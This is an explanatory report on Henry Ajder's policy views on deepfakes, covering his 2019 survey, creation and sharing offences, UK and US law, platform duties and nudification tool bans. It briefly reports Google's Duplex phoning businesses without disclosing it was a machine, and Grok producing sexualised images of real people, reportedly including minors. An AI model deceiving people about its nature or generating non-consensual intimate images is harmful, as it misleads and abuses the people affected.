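# Henry Ajder's policy recommendations on regulating deepfakes and synthetic media

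## Who is Henry Ajder, and what does he think law can do about deepfakes?

Henry Ajder is a British researcher, adviser and broadcaster who has tracked deepfakes since 2018. The word "deepfake" now usually means a realistic AI-made image, recording or video that shows a person doing or saying something they never did or said. Synthetic media is a broader term for any image, audio or video generated or altered with AI. Ajder became known for a 2019 survey of deepfake videos, almost all of which were pornographic. Companies and journalists have sought his advice since.

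Ajder has given his views on law mostly in individual interview answers, so the date of each answer matters. Angler's interview *Henry Ajder* (2021) contains the most compact version. In it, Ajder wanted the law to treat sharing a sexual deepfake, or making one in order to share it, as akin to sexual harassment or assault. A sexual deepfake is a synthetic sexual or nude image of a real person, made without that person's consent. He wanted the state to prosecute so that victims would not have to sue, and he opposed a ban on the underlying technology. He called the law "by no means a silver bullet" because people who post this material are often anonymous and may live anywhere. For that reason, he is also interested in what he calls friction, meaning measures that make harmful tools harder to find and use.

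Ajder studied philosophy at Warwick and then at Cambridge, where he took an MPhil and specialised in perception, as he said in a December 2019 interview for the European Science-Media Hub's *A scientist's opinion*. He then researched the ethics of new technologies at Nesta, a British innovation foundation. By 2019 he was head of communications and research analysis at Deeptrace (later called Sensity AI), an Amsterdam start-up that was building what he described as an anti-virus for deepfakes.

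### The 2019 survey

*The State of Deepfakes* (2019), by Ajder, Patrini and colleagues at Deeptrace, counted 14,678 deepfake videos online, up 84% from the 7,964 the company had counted in December 2018. The report rounded this up to "almost 100%".

They collected the data in June and July 2019. Through Google searches for phrases like "deepfake porn website" and links from forums, they found nine sites devoted to deepfake pornography, which held 13,254 videos. They also searched for "deepfake" on the ten most visited mainstream pornography sites and found another 802 videos on eight of them. Together, the videos on these pornography sites make up 96% of the total, a widely quoted figure. The remaining videos, about 622, came from YouTube and a few smaller video hosts.

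The team counted the two kinds of video differently. Searching YouTube for "deepfake" mostly brings up videos *about* deepfakes, so the team counted only channels that published little besides deepfakes. This method would miss a single comic face-swap posted on an ordinary channel, so the 96% is probably somewhat too high. But the two kinds would be equally common only if the team had missed more than twenty harmless videos for each one it found.

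The finding that the victims were all women comes from only five of the dedicated sites. The team took names from the video titles on those sites and looked them up in Wikidata, a public database of notable people and things, to get each person's gender, nationality and profession. Of the women identified, 99% worked in entertainment, and a quarter were South Korean K-pop singers. "We didn't find a single deepfake pornographic video of a man," Ajder said in IEEE Spectrum's *World's First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*.

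This method works reasonably well for celebrities but poorly for everyone else. A schoolteacher has no Wikidata entry, so a video of her would be missing from the demographic figures. The 99% figure is therefore not evidence that private individuals were safe, and Ajder told the European Science-Media Hub that he had come across several who were not.

He soon found many more in a follow-up study, which UnHerd reported on in 2020. The study, with Ajder as lead author, examined a bot on the messaging app Telegram that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. More than 100,000 of these images were circulating in public channels, and a count of videos on websites would have missed them all. Most of the images showed private individuals, and some showed underage girls.

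The 2019 report anticipated this in its case study of DeepNude, an app that did the same job in 30 seconds per picture. Its makers had trained it on images of women, and it did not work on men. It drew 545,162 visits in June 2019. Its makers withdrew it within days of its launch, but by then others were already repackaging the software. The claim that *only* women are targets is now out of date. In Tech Times UK's *Fake AI Photos of Callum Turner With Dua Lipa* (2026), Vinay Patel described accounts on X that use AI to undress male celebrities in real paparazzi photographs.

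The survey is good evidence of what people were publishing on the open, English-language web in mid-2019. The 134 million views on the four largest sites for which the team had figures are evidence that the material had an audience. Neither number measures how many women were harmed, how many people made the material, or how many viewers believed a fake was real. Ajder conceded to IEEE Spectrum that his team had largely skipped the dark web and had not looked much beyond English-language sites. Two outside researchers, Siwei Lyu and Siddharth Garg, called the report a good start but said a university, rather than a private company, should lead the next count, with peer review. Their objection was reasonable because Deeptrace sold protection against deepfakes and so had a commercial interest in the results.

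### Why the line is hard to draw

In 2019 Ajder told the European Science-Media Hub that "deepfake" meant "the malicious use of AI-generated synthetic media", a narrower sense than most people use now. He admitted in the same answer that the definition was shaky, because it was unclear whether Siri, Snapchat filters and the image processing in an iPhone camera counted. His definition also excluded responsible, labelled satire, which people commonly called deepfakes. When TechInformed (2024) asked him in June 2024 whether deepfakes are necessarily bad, he replied that it depends on what the word covers, and that no agreed definition exists.

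In his 2019 article for The Next Web, *The ethics of deepfakes aren't always black and white*, Ajder coined the word "greyfakes" for uses of synthetic media that are neither plainly good nor plainly bad. One of his examples was recreating the dead. A film studio may bring back an actor respectfully, a company may use John F. Kennedy's likeness to sell products, and a bereaved family may find that a copy of a father's voice either comforts them or stops them from recovering. Another example was Google's Duplex, an assistant that telephoned businesses in a voice with human pauses and "mhmmm"s, and at first did not disclose that it was a machine. Ajder argued that such uses can turn out well or badly whatever their makers intended. He called for a code of practice and a public discussion, but did not ask for legislation.

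The third example is the most awkward for a lawmaker. The pornography company Naughty America offered to put paying customers into custom scenes, with the consent of everyone involved. Ajder doubted that such a service could grow without people uploading somebody else's face. He told Jezebel in 2021 that the performer whose body appears in the scene would presumably have to consent too, and that checking consent properly might take contracts, passports and video calls.

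A law that defines deepfakes by technique would also cover photos taken with phone cameras, while one that defines them by malice would require prosecutors to prove a state of mind. Sexual deepfakes largely avoid this problem because a statute can define the offence by what the image shows and whether the person in it consented. This is probably one reason Ajder's legal recommendations are firmest on sexual deepfakes. He prefers the term "deepfake image abuse" to "deepfake pornography" because he thinks "pornography" suggests consent.

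### From existing laws to specific ones

In December 2019, Ajder told the European Science-Media Hub that new laws might be necessary in some cases, but that existing laws, perhaps amended, could deal with much of the harm. He thought part of the debate was sensational. Two years later, he told Jezebel that "we probably do need specific laws" to recognise the particular harms of the new technology.

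This looks like a change of emphasis more than a change of mind. His 2019 answer left room for new laws, and in 2021 he still thought that police who identified a culprit could well bring a charge of harassment or indecent communications. He was also speaking in 2019 about all deepfakes, including those used for fraud, which is a crime whatever tool is used. Jezebel was asking about sexual images, where the older offences fit less well. Harassment in English law requires a course of conduct, and a single upload may not amount to one.

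Deepfakes had also become easier to make. One service in the 2019 survey needed 250 photographs of the target and two days of processing to make a video. In 2021 Ajder found a website where users uploaded one photograph of a face and chose a pornographic clip from a library. The site disappeared the day after the journalist Karen Hao wrote about it in *MIT Technology Review*, but he expected others to replace it. "You can't regulate mathematics," he told Jezebel.

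Ajder's preference for criminal over civil law seems to be new in 2021. He expressed it to both Jezebel and Angler, but not in the 2019 interview. He preferred criminal law because in a civil case the victim has to bring the claim and pay for it, though he was less certain about people who make a sexual deepfake and keep it to themselves. He told Angler that prosecution also needs resources, and a case from October 2026 shows why. According to Tech Times UK's *'I Felt Utterly Degraded'* (2026), the British broadcaster Narinder Kaur said that more than 20 pornographic fakes of her had circulated on X despite her repeated reports to police.

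Ajder has taken a moderate position on AI regulation more broadly. "Regulating AI is essential," he told the European Science-Media Hub (2023), comparing the field to the Wild West, but he warned that unreasonable hurdles would push founders out of Europe. When TechInformed asked him in 2024 what the new AI laws had left out, he named the legal status of copyrighted training data and did not mention deepfakes.

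### Present abuse before hypothetical elections

Ajder's ranking of harms has changed less than his view of laws. In a 2019 Tech Times article, he complained that "the debate is all about the politics or fraud" while people forgot a form of abuse that was already hurting women. He complained again to Jezebel in 2021 that politicians treated the women deepfakes were already hurting with less urgency than medium-term worries about disinformation. He spoke of "millions" of women, far more than his own published counts could support.

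As of 2021, Ajder knew of no significant case in which a realistic fake video of someone had done the political damage predicted in headlines. The political harm he had seen came from people dismissing *real* footage as fake, which researchers call the liar's dividend. The 2019 report describes an example from Gabon, where President Ali Bongo had been out of sight for months when the government released a video of his New Year's address. He looked odd, and opponents declared it a deepfake. A week later, soldiers attempted a coup and cited his appearance in the video. Forensic analysts found no sign of manipulation, and the government said that Bongo had had a stroke.

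By June 2024 he had softened this a little. He agreed with TechInformed that Britain was about to have its first "deepfake election", and he called cloned voices by far the most potent kind of deepfake. A fake recording of Sadiq Khan, the Mayor of London, talking about pro-Palestinian marches had worried him. But he thought it had mainly emboldened people who already disliked Khan, and he said that no study had yet concluded that a deepfake had caused anyone to lose a seat. That was a fair description of the evidence at the time, though the lack of such a study is only weak evidence that deepfakes have no effect. It also considers only election results, whereas Khan feared violence, and Ajder thought he was right to be concerned.

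The old ranking is most outdated on fraud. In 2019 the best-known case was a British energy firm that wired $243,000 after a call from someone who sounded like its parent company's chief executive, though Ajder cautioned that nobody had proved the voice was synthetic. Since then a finance worker in Hong Kong has sent $25 million to fraudsters who impersonated his colleagues on a video call, a case recounted in Expert Insights' *The Danger Of AI Deepfakes With Reality Defender CEO Ben Colman*. Batey (2026), in *Donald Trump tops list of most 'Deepfaked Celebrities'*, reported research estimating that deepfake fraud cases rose by almost 1,000% during 2025. That percentage is hard to interpret without the starting number, and it may partly reflect better reporting. Still, deepfake fraud is no longer hypothetical, and Ajder told TechInformed in 2024 that it was happening at scale.

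Sexual deepfakes keep their place on the list despite this. In September 2026 the Manhattan District Attorney seized twelve websites with videos depicting some 1,200 people. Bradbury (2026), in *12 celebrity deepfake websites seized by Manhattan DA*, called it the largest known seizure of its kind. If the test is current harm, fraud now belongs alongside image abuse, and the evidence that deepfakes swing elections is the weakest of the three. Ajder's order may still hold for new legislation, since fraud is already illegal.

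### Interests and influence

Ajder has worked for and advised organisations that the rules he discusses would affect. His closest tie was to Metaphysic, the company behind the viral DeepTomCruise videos, where he was head of policy according to Jesus College, Cambridge's *Henry Ajder*. While there, he set up Synthetic Futures, which The Japan Times (2021) described as an industry group. He now runs his own consultancy, Latent Space Advisory.

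In *Building products with partnership and accountability*, Meta lists Ajder as a member of the policy advisory council for Reality Labs, its virtual and augmented reality division. The council has no decision-making power, and Meta does not say there whether it pays members.

The evidence for his other ties comes from biographical notes, which usually originate with their subject. The University of Cambridge's *Henry Ajder* describes him as advising Adobe and "the UK Government". SXSW London's *Henry Ajder* adds Synthesia, which sells AI-generated video presenters. Champions Speakers, an agency that offers him for events, lists roles with the Home Office (Britain's interior ministry) and Adobe, dated 2023, and with Synthesia and GetReal, dated 2025. None of these notes discloses a fee.

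Adobe, GetReal Security and Meta all have commercial interests in deepfake policy. Adobe promotes content credentials, which let creators show where a piece of media came from, and one of its executives told IT Brief UK that legislation could speed up their adoption. GetReal Security sells deepfake detection. A platform company like Meta would bear the cost of any legal duty to remove fakes.

It is harder to show that any of this has influenced his opinions. In June 2019, when he worked for Deeptrace, a company that sold detection, he was already defending benign uses of synthetic media. In the same period he told Fortune (2019) that truly indistinguishable deepfakes "aren't here on a large scale yet", which was not a strong argument for buying Deeptrace's product. In 2024 he told TechInformed that no detection tool gets it right every time. His views on labelling and detection probably deserve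 a little more scrutiny than his views on sexual deepfakes, where it is less obvious that his clients could gain.

Promoters have been less careful in describing his influence on legislation. The speaker agency A-Speakers says that he "directly influenced global AI legislation". The World Economic Forum biography credits his research with shaping laws in Britain, the United States and India, and Jesus College makes a similar but vaguer claim. None of them names a law, so their claims can't be checked. There is one small trace in California, where a state Assembly member's website reposted the Tech Times article about the 2019 survey, which shows that a legislator's office was paying attention. But the same article reported that California had already banned political and pornographic deepfakes. Bills take months to pass, so a survey that had come out only days earlier can hardly have prompted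 the bans.

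## Should making a sexual deepfake be a crime, or only sharing it?

Countries that have legislated against sexual deepfakes mostly punish sharing. A sharing offence makes it a crime to pass on an intimate image, real or synthetic, without the consent of the person it shows. A smaller but growing number of countries also have a creation offence, which makes it a crime to make such an image even if nobody else ever sees it, according to Bailie's *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (2026), a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly. England and Wales have had one since February 2026, although the official law reform body advised against it in 2022. In 2021, Ajder had not quite decided whether making a sexual deepfake privately should be a crime, but he was already clear about who should bring the case.

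### Prosecution or a lawsuit

Ajder preferred prosecution because it spares the victim the cost of a lawsuit. In 2021 he told Jezebel that some American states were introducing criminal laws, without naming them. Hermiston Herald's *Deepfake porn*, from around early 2024, listed Texas, New York, Minnesota, Virginia, Georgia and Hawaii as having passed laws on the subject, some of which covered only distribution.

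These laws vary a good deal. Texas's 2023 offence originally covered only videos made with intent to deceive. A man who labelled his video as fake could argue that he had deceived nobody, though the label would hardly help the woman in it. Texas now covers "deep fake media" more generally, and producing or distributing it carries up to a year in prison, while wilfully generating a sexual deepfake in Florida carries up to five years, as Bailie reports. Federal criminal law, under the Take It Down Act, punishes people who publish these images or threaten to, but not people who only make them.

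The DEFIANCE Act would let victims bring civil suits. Under the text that the US Senate passed in July 2024, a victim could sue anyone who knowingly disclosed or solicited a sexual deepfake of her, or who made or possessed one intending to disclose it. The Senate passed the bill again in January 2026. It appears not to have become law by August 2026, since Bailie's summary from that month includes only one federal law, the Take It Down Act. Even if the bill becomes law, the 2024 wording probably wouldn't let a victim sue a man who made an image purely for himself.

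Cost is a good reason to prefer prosecution, but a better one is probably that the victim often does not know who made the image. Police can seize and search a phone, whereas a private claimant has to pay lawyers to ask a court for records that might identify the defendant. On the other hand, a civil claimant doesn't need to persuade a prosecutor to take the case, has to meet a lower standard of proof, and can ask for compensation. Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University who campaigned for the British creation offence, wants victims to have both routes. Ajder's argument is compatible with that, because his point about cost is an objection to making victims rely on lawsuits alone.

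### Ajder and the pervert's dilemma

In October 2021, Ajder gave Angler the wording "creating to share or sharing", which covers someone who makes an image in order to post it but not someone who makes one for private use. He discussed private making with Jezebel, where he called sharing the primary offence and described an open debate about whether there should also be a "simple making offence" for people who do not intend to share. He was inclined to think that making such an image violates the victim's dignity and creates something that could do great harm. He did not go as far as calling for a new crime, but said that private making, "if not explicitly made criminal", should be "highly discouraged".

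Ajder's position had hardened by January 2024, when he told MIT Technology Review that he favoured laws and public campaigns that treat people who make sexual deepfakes as sex offenders. He made all of these remarks before Britain made creating such deepfakes an offence, so he was not judging how Parliament drafted it.

The philosopher Carl Öhman called the debate Ajder was describing the "pervert's dilemma". Most people believe that it is wrong to make a pornographic video of someone without consent, but that there is normally nothing wrong with having a private sexual fantasy about someone. Suppose a man makes such a video, and the technology guarantees that the woman in it will never find out and that nobody else can ever see it. It is then hard to say how the video differs from a fantasy, since in both cases he has used what he knows of her appearance to produce a sexual image for himself.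 If there is no relevant difference, one of the two beliefs must be wrong.

Öhman answers that the difference between sexual deepfakes and ordinary fantasies disappears only because the example leaves out the social setting. He argues that the practice of making sexual deepfakes, taken as a whole, helps reduce women as a group to sexual objects in a way that ordinary fantasies do not, even if nobody can show that a particular video harmed the woman in it.

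This may well explain what is wrong with the practice, but it is an awkward basis for convicting one man, because his video adds almost nothing to the total. It also suggests that a deepfake of a man is less wrong than a deepfake of a woman, a distinction that English law does not draw. Legislators can answer the dilemma more easily by rejecting the guarantee in the example, because real files leak. A man can send one by accident, lose the phone it is on, or fall out with the woman and decide to share it. Criminal law often punishes people for creating a risk, and a fantasy, unlike a file, cannot leak. Ajder's worry about creating a harmful object therefore holds up better against the dilemma than his appeal to dignity does.

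### The Law Commission's objections

The Law Commission is an independent body that advises the government on law reform in England and Wales. Its *Intimate Image Abuse* (2022) recommended a sharing offence that would cover deepfakes, but recommended against a creation offence. The commissioners accepted that making these images might be common and noted that one nudification site, which produced fake nudes from photographs of clothed women, had received 38 million hits in the first eight months of 2021. But on the evidence they had heard, most of the harm came from sharing images or threatening to.

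According to *Deepfake porn and the Law Commission's final report on intimate image abuse* (Allen, 2022), the Commission thought that a woman who does not know about a sexual deepfake of her suffers little or no harm from it, so banning people from making one would interfere too much with their freedom of expression. It saw secretly taking a real intimate photograph as different, because that invades her privacy more tangibly, whether or not she ever learns of it.

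Allen accuses the Commission of inconsistency because it also recommended that prosecutors should not have to prove harm in intimate image cases. She argues that the wrong must therefore lie in the act and not in its consequences. Her argument doesn't quite work. Drunk driving is an offence because drunk drivers tend to hurt people, yet prosecutors do not have to prove that a particular driver hurt anyone. The Commission could likewise hold that sharing tends to cause harm and making does not, without requiring proof of harm in each case.

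McGlynn's comparison with voyeurism is harder to answer. A man who secretly films a woman undressing, for sexual gratification, commits a crime even if he shows nobody and she never finds out. If her ignorance does not excuse him, it can't excuse a man who makes a deepfake either. The Commission can still reply that the secret film reveals something true about her body and the deepfake does not. That difference is real and probably justifies a lighter sentence, but it is a poor reason for having no offence at all. As Allen notes, the Commission itself called making a deepfake a violation of the woman's sexual autonomy, and an image can violate it without being accurate.

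Free expression seems a weak defense for making a realistic sexual image of someone without their consent. Allen and McGlynn argue that deepfakes also restrict women's expression, because women who fear them post fewer photographs and withdraw from public life. That is plausible, but the research Allen cites concerns online abuse and the sharing of real intimate images, so it provides less evidence about the effects of deepfakes that are never shared.

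The Commission also opposed making possession a crime, partly because people could break the law by forgetting where they had stored an old picture. This seems right, but the argument doesn't apply to creating a deepfake, because nobody does that by forgetting something.

The remaining objection is that a creation offence would be hard to enforce, because police will rarely learn of an image that its maker keeps to himself. McGlynn replies that plenty of worthwhile laws are hard to enforce, and that a creation offence also puts pressure on companies. After the government proposed one in 2024, the largest deepfake pornography site and a nudification app blocked visitors from the UK. The timing doesn't prove that the proposal caused this, and a determined user can get round a block, but blocking adds the kind of friction that Ajder wants. McGlynn also cites a survey in which most people who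 admitted to image-based abuse said that criminal penalties would have been the best deterrent. This evidence is weaker, because people are not very good at judging what would have stopped them.

On balance, the case for a creation offence is good, provided that the penalty is modest. Ajder's 2021 wording, "creating to share", would have been harder to use because prosecutors would have had to prove what the maker intended to do with the image. The government's 2024 proposal had a similar weakness, since it required proof that the maker wanted sexual gratification or meant to cause alarm, humiliation or distress. McGlynn warned that police tend to drop cases when they have to prove a motive. Ward (2025), in *The Weaponisation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, also argued that the offence should depend on consent, as it does in the final version.

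### The law in England and Wales

Until 2024, a person could share a sexual deepfake in England and Wales without committing the main offence against sharing private sexual images. That offence dated from 2015, applied only to people who intended to cause distress, and excluded pictures altered to make them sexual. According to the Law Commission's *Taking, making and sharing intimate images without consent*, the government agreed in November 2022 to implement the Commission's advice. Parliament enacted new sharing offences in the Online Safety Act 2023. They took effect on 31 January 2024 as section 66B of the Sexual Offences Act 2003.

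Section 66B applies to any photograph or film that "shows, or appears to show" a person in an intimate state, which includes deepfakes. A person commits the basic offence by intentionally sharing one without the subject's consent and without reasonably believing that the subject consents. Motive is irrelevant to the basic offence, but a defendant can avoid conviction by proving a reasonable excuse. The maximum sentence is six months in prison, or two years if the defendant meant to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or shared the image for their own or someone else's sexual gratification. Threatening to share an image also carries up to two years, and the prosecution need not prove that the image exists.

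The creation offence came later. Ministers first planned to put it in a crime bill, then moved it to a data bill already before the House of Lords, as Solicitors Journal's *Deepfakes and the criminal law* explains. It is now in section 138 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. Davies-Jones, the minister responsible for victims, announced its start date, 6 February 2026, in *Commencement of offences relating to the creation of deepfake intimate images* (2026), a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee. In it, Davies-Jones abandons the Commission's view of harm, writing that creating such an image "has the potential to cause profound and lasting harm".

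A person commits the offence by intentionally creating a "purported intimate image" of another person without consent and without a reasonable belief in consent. The image must look like a photograph or film, which excludes obvious cartoons. It must also appear to show an adult, because older laws already cover indecent images of children. Brightening or cropping a real nude photograph is not covered, because it adds nothing intimate to the image. As with the basic sharing offence, a defendant who proves a reasonable excuse has a defence, and the government must publish a review of that defence by early February 2028.

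The maximum sentence is six months, which is light by international standards, and only magistrates can try the case. According to Bailie, the maximum for creating a sexual deepfake is seven years in South Korea, three years in the Australian state of Victoria and one year in the Netherlands. In South Korea, people can also go to prison for up to three years for possessing or even watching one.

Section 138 also makes it a crime to ask someone else for such an image, even if nobody makes it. This covers cases like that of Jodie, a campaigner using a pseudonym. A man she knew gave her photographs and details to a deepfake forum, where a video of her was made and shared. He would now commit an offence as soon as he posted the request. Someone who types a prompt into a nudification tool is probably creating the image rather than requesting it, though the Act does not mention prompts.

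The official legislation website labels the offence in *Requesting the creation of purported intimate image of adult* as applying to England and Wales. Some accounts describe all this as UK law, probably because the same website labels section 138 "U.K." The section has that label because parts of it amend UK-wide laws, such as the Armed Forces Act. In August 2026 Scotland and Northern Ireland were still working on their own creation offences.

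### One image, step by step

Suppose a man in Leeds makes a fake nude of an adult colleague, keeps it for a while, threatens to post it, and then posts it.

| What he does | 31 January 2024 to 5 February 2026 | Since 6 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the image | No intimate image offence | Crime, up to six months |
| Keeps it | No offence | Still no offence in itself |
| Threatens to post it | Crime, up to two years | Same |
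| Posts it | Crime, up to six months, or two years if he meant to distress her or did it for sexual gratification | Same |

The creation offence is not retrospective, so the date he made the image matters. If he made it in January 2026 and police find it on his laptop in March, he has committed no intimate image offence unless he shares it or threatens to. If he made it in March, the court can also take his laptop, because the Act treats anything containing the image as something he used to commit the crime.

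The time limits are odder, because prosecutors can have longer to charge someone with making an image than with sharing it. They normally have six months from the date of an offence to bring a case that only magistrates can try. For creation, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* gives them up to three years, as long as they act within six months of having enough evidence. If he posted the image as a joke and his colleague found out eight months later, it may be too late to charge him with the basic sharing offence, but he could still be tried for making the image. The six-month limit does not apply to the more serious sharing offences, which can go to a Crown Court. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* gives basic sharing the same three years as creation, but that provision had not taken effect by July 2026.

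### Anonymous and foreign offenders

There is little evidence yet on how prosecutions are going. In July 2025 Ward found no UK case law directly on the subject, though there may have been convictions, because magistrates' decisions rarely enter the law reports. In April 2026, two months after the creation offence took effect, DLA Piper's *How the law is catching up with AI 'deepfakes'* still called enforcement against anonymous offenders "the real test".

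Ajder's warning about anonymity applies to some offenders much more than others. Jodie's case involved somebody she knew, and police can find a colleague, classmate or former partner. The new offence may be most useful in such cases. Police might find the original deepfake on a man's computer but be unable to prove that he controlled the anonymous account that posted it. Before February 2026 he could have avoided charges, but now they can charge him with making it. Victims still need police to investigate first, as Narinder Kaur's experience of repeatedly reporting fakes on X shows.

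Foreign offenders are a harder problem, and Ajder's pessimism still looks right. A man in England who requests a deepfake commits a crime wherever the person he asks lives, but a stranger abroad who makes it is hard to prosecute. Extradition treaties usually cover only offences punishable by at least a year in prison, and creation is punishable by six months. Once ministers bring it into force, Schedule 13 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* will extend the more serious sharing offences to British nationals who commit them overseas. It will not extend the creation offence, or cover foreigners who post from their own countries. Since 29 June 2026, section 99 of the same Act has also allowed prosecutors to charge people who make or supply the tools.

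## What should platforms, app stores and toolmakers have to do?

Ajder argues for friction because nobody can recall software once people have copied it. In October 2021 he compared malicious deepfake tools to Pandora's box, telling Angler that the underlying code was in many public repositories, that a programmer could rebuild it from scratch, and that whenever one site closed another would appear. This was why he said that nobody can regulate mathematics. Many of the tools are also adapted from harmless software, such as a program for making AI art, so banning every technology that could produce a deepfake would stop a lot of legitimate work.

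Determined people will always find the tools, but most people are less determined, so Ajder wanted companies to make the tools hard enough to find that casual users give up. He wanted app stores, vendors and platforms to remove malicious apps, especially ones disguised as something else, but leave ordinary face-swap apps alone. He told Jezebel that hosting services could help by responding to reports, and he thought internet service providers might be able to block known sites that people reach directly. He did not say which of these steps the law should require.

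Ajder has since used the phrase "perverse customer journey" for a related idea. In marketing, a customer journey is the path from first hearing about a product to buying and using it. The World Economic Forum, which published his article on the idea, describes it as a way to understand how bad actors misuse generative AI and where intervention would work best. For a nudification tool, this suggests asking how a man hears about it, where he finds it, how he pays, and where he posts the result, because another company usually provides a service at each step.

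### What happened to DeepNude

DeepNude, an app whose makers withdrew it within days in June 2019, is a good test of these measures. App stores could do nothing about the original, because its makers offered it as a download from their own website. Ajder told Jezebel that press coverage brought so much traffic that the tool went down, but by then people had copies. He said it was later available as raw code and as easy-to-use websites, and he called the Telegram bot he investigated in 2020 "a kind of a Frankenstein mutation" of the tool.

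Each version has a different weakness. The code-hosting service GitHub deleted copies of DeepNude in July 2019, but anyone who had already downloaded one could still upload it elsewhere. Still, Ajder pointed out that the early tools required good hardware and some programming knowledge, so someone who can find only the code may well give up.

A website removes that obstacle, but its host can take it offline, search engines can drop it from their results, and internet providers can block it. The operator can then move to a new address, and users can get round a block with a virtual private network, which makes them appear to be in another country. Ajder left search engines off his lists in both 2021 interviews, which is surprising because his team had relied heavily on Google to find deepfake pornography sites for the 2019 survey.

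The Telegram bot is much harder for outsiders to block. An internet provider cannot easily block one bot without blocking all of Telegram, and an app store's main threat is to remove Telegram altogether, which would punish millions of people who have never heard of the bot. Only Telegram can delete the bot without affecting its other users. Making such a tool harder to use therefore depends on one company's cooperation, and the tool's operators can choose the company least likely to cooperate.

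There is little good evidence on whether closures reduce total use. A proper test would count users across all the clones before and after a closure, and the 2019 report's count of visits to DeepNude gives only a baseline for one site. Because the bot was easier to use than DeepNude, its later success is weak evidence that the closure achieved nothing. It is better evidence of what happens when one tool closes and nobody acts against its successors. In May 2025 the largest deepfake pornography site shut down permanently, saying that a critical service provider had cut it off. This shows that a supplier can force even a big site to close, though some of the site's users presumably went elsewhere.

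Ajder told Angler that campaigns like those against revenge pornography could make clear that creating or sharing these images is a crime, but he called greater awareness "a double-edged sword" because it might send new users to the tools. The same coverage of DeepNude both advertised the app and brought it down. A campaign can avoid most of the risk by explaining the law and the harm without naming any tool. Journalists have a harder choice, because naming a site may be what gets it closed.

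### Removing the images

Most of the new law on platforms deals with images, whereas the friction Ajder recommended was mainly for tools. Britain's main statute is the Online Safety Act 2023, which the communications regulator Ofcom enforces against search engines and services where users share content with each other. A platform must swiftly remove any illegal content it becomes aware of. It has further duties for the "priority" offences listed in the Act. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that a platform must use proportionate measures to prevent people from encountering priority content, minimise the time it stays up, and manage the risk that people will use the service to commit the offence. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

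Intimate image abuse already has priority status. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gives the same status to the offences of creating a sexual deepfake and requesting one, according to *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026), a summary by the law firm Osborne Clarke. Once the change takes effect, a platform with its own image generator should have to manage the risk that people will use the generator to make such images, as well as the risk that they will post them.

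Since 30 September 2026, Ofcom's codes have also recommended that certain services use hash matching, which Ofcom's *Platforms should use detection technology to stop spread of illegal intimate images* (2026) describes as converting images into digital fingerprints. A platform compares the fingerprint of each upload with a database of known images and judges whether a match is illegal. Companies that don't use hash matching must show they have an equally effective alternative. With StopNCII, the tool Ofcom recommends, a woman can make the fingerprint on her own phone without sending the picture to anyone.

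Fingerprinting is useful against an image that people keep reposting, but not against a new deepfake that nobody has reported. A woman who doesn't know an image exists also can't submit its fingerprint.

The Crime and Policing Act adds a 48-hour deadline. Once an intimate image is reported, platforms will have to remove it and search engines will have to stop people from finding it through their results within that time. Anyone who ignores a formal Ofcom decision requiring this commits a crime. Ministers can also appoint "trusted flaggers" to report images, and set up a register of images that companies must keep off their services. Parliament passed the Act in April 2026, but the practical rules were not ready by the autumn. On 9 September Ofcom (2026) said it would consult on changes to its codes by the end of the year.

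The United States was first to impose a takedown duty, through the Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025. Since May 2026, platforms have had to offer a reporting process, remove a reported intimate image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, enforces this duty. The Act also makes publishing a sexual deepfake an offence, with up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. For an adult victim, prosecutors must show that the publisher intended or caused harm, which the basic British sharing offence does not require. The Act does not ban nudification tools, and it exempts internet providers from the takedown duty, so it omits much of Ajder's list.

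### The risk of removing too much

Civil liberties groups object that a 48-hour limit will lead platforms to delete lawful material. Companies risk a penalty for leaving up an illegal image, but the American Act protects them if they remove a lawful one in good faith. Small platforms with few moderators will probably remove whatever people report. Someone could therefore report consensual adult work, a newsworthy photograph or a crude political joke to get it taken down. Donald Trump strengthened the critics' case in March 2025 when he told Congress that he would use the bill for himself too.

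The danger is real, but smaller than it would be under a duty to remove "harmful" or "misleading" posts. Intimate images are a fairly narrow category, and an American removal request must come from the person shown, or someone acting for them, with a signature and a statement of good faith. Leaving a sexual deepfake up also does more harm than wrongly removing a picture, because a platform can restore the picture but can't retrieve copies of the deepfake that strangers have saved. A short deadline therefore seems right for this material.

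The weak point in the American Act is that it gives the person who posted the image no statutory right to contest its removal, whereas British platforms must let users complain when their posts are taken down. Adding an appeal would do victims little harm if the image stayed down until the platform had decided.

### Banning the tools

Britain's ban on nudification tools, in force since June 2026, applies to both companies and individuals and covers making, adapting, supplying or possessing a tool. Many operators, like the people who post the images, are anonymous or abroad, but their hosts, payment companies and app stores often are not. The ban may make the tools harder to get and use, because it gives respectable companies a much stronger reason to drop a customer whose whole business is a crime.

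It is hard to decide what counts as a nudification tool. Osborne Clarke describes the target as a program, service or "information in electronic form" used to create, or help create, purported intimate images. An app that advertises undressing women clearly qualifies. A general image model is harder to classify because it can produce nudes as well as other images, and its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) are information in electronic form.

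This worries open-source developers, who publish models that anyone can download and alter. A developer cannot supervise what a stranger does with a copy, and if publishing a general model carries a risk of prosecution, the careful developers will stop first. That could reduce legitimate use more than abuse. Ajder's 2021 position suggests a sensible answer, since he wanted to act against malicious tools without banning everything that might be misused. The law can punish the person who adapts a general model for undressing people, or markets it for that purpose, and leave the original developer alone. Some people would still get hold of an adapted copy, but a policy based on friction already assumes that some abuse will continue.

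The European Union has also reportedly banned AI nudification systems, effective December 2026. It will face the same question about general models, and an earlier case involving one of them shows why the question matters.

### Grok

In January 2026, users discovered that Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, would turn ordinary photographs of real people into sexualised images. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* lists women, celebrities, politicians and reportedly minors among those targeted. People made the images through Grok's account on X, Musk's social network, and spread them there too, without having to find a forum or install anything.

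Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later into whether the company had assessed the risk of these images and removed them quickly enough. X said it had brought in measures to address the problem. The European Commission opened an inquiry on 26 January. Britain's data protection regulator opened another on 3 February into whether X and xAI had used people's personal data lawfully and built suitable safeguards into Grok.

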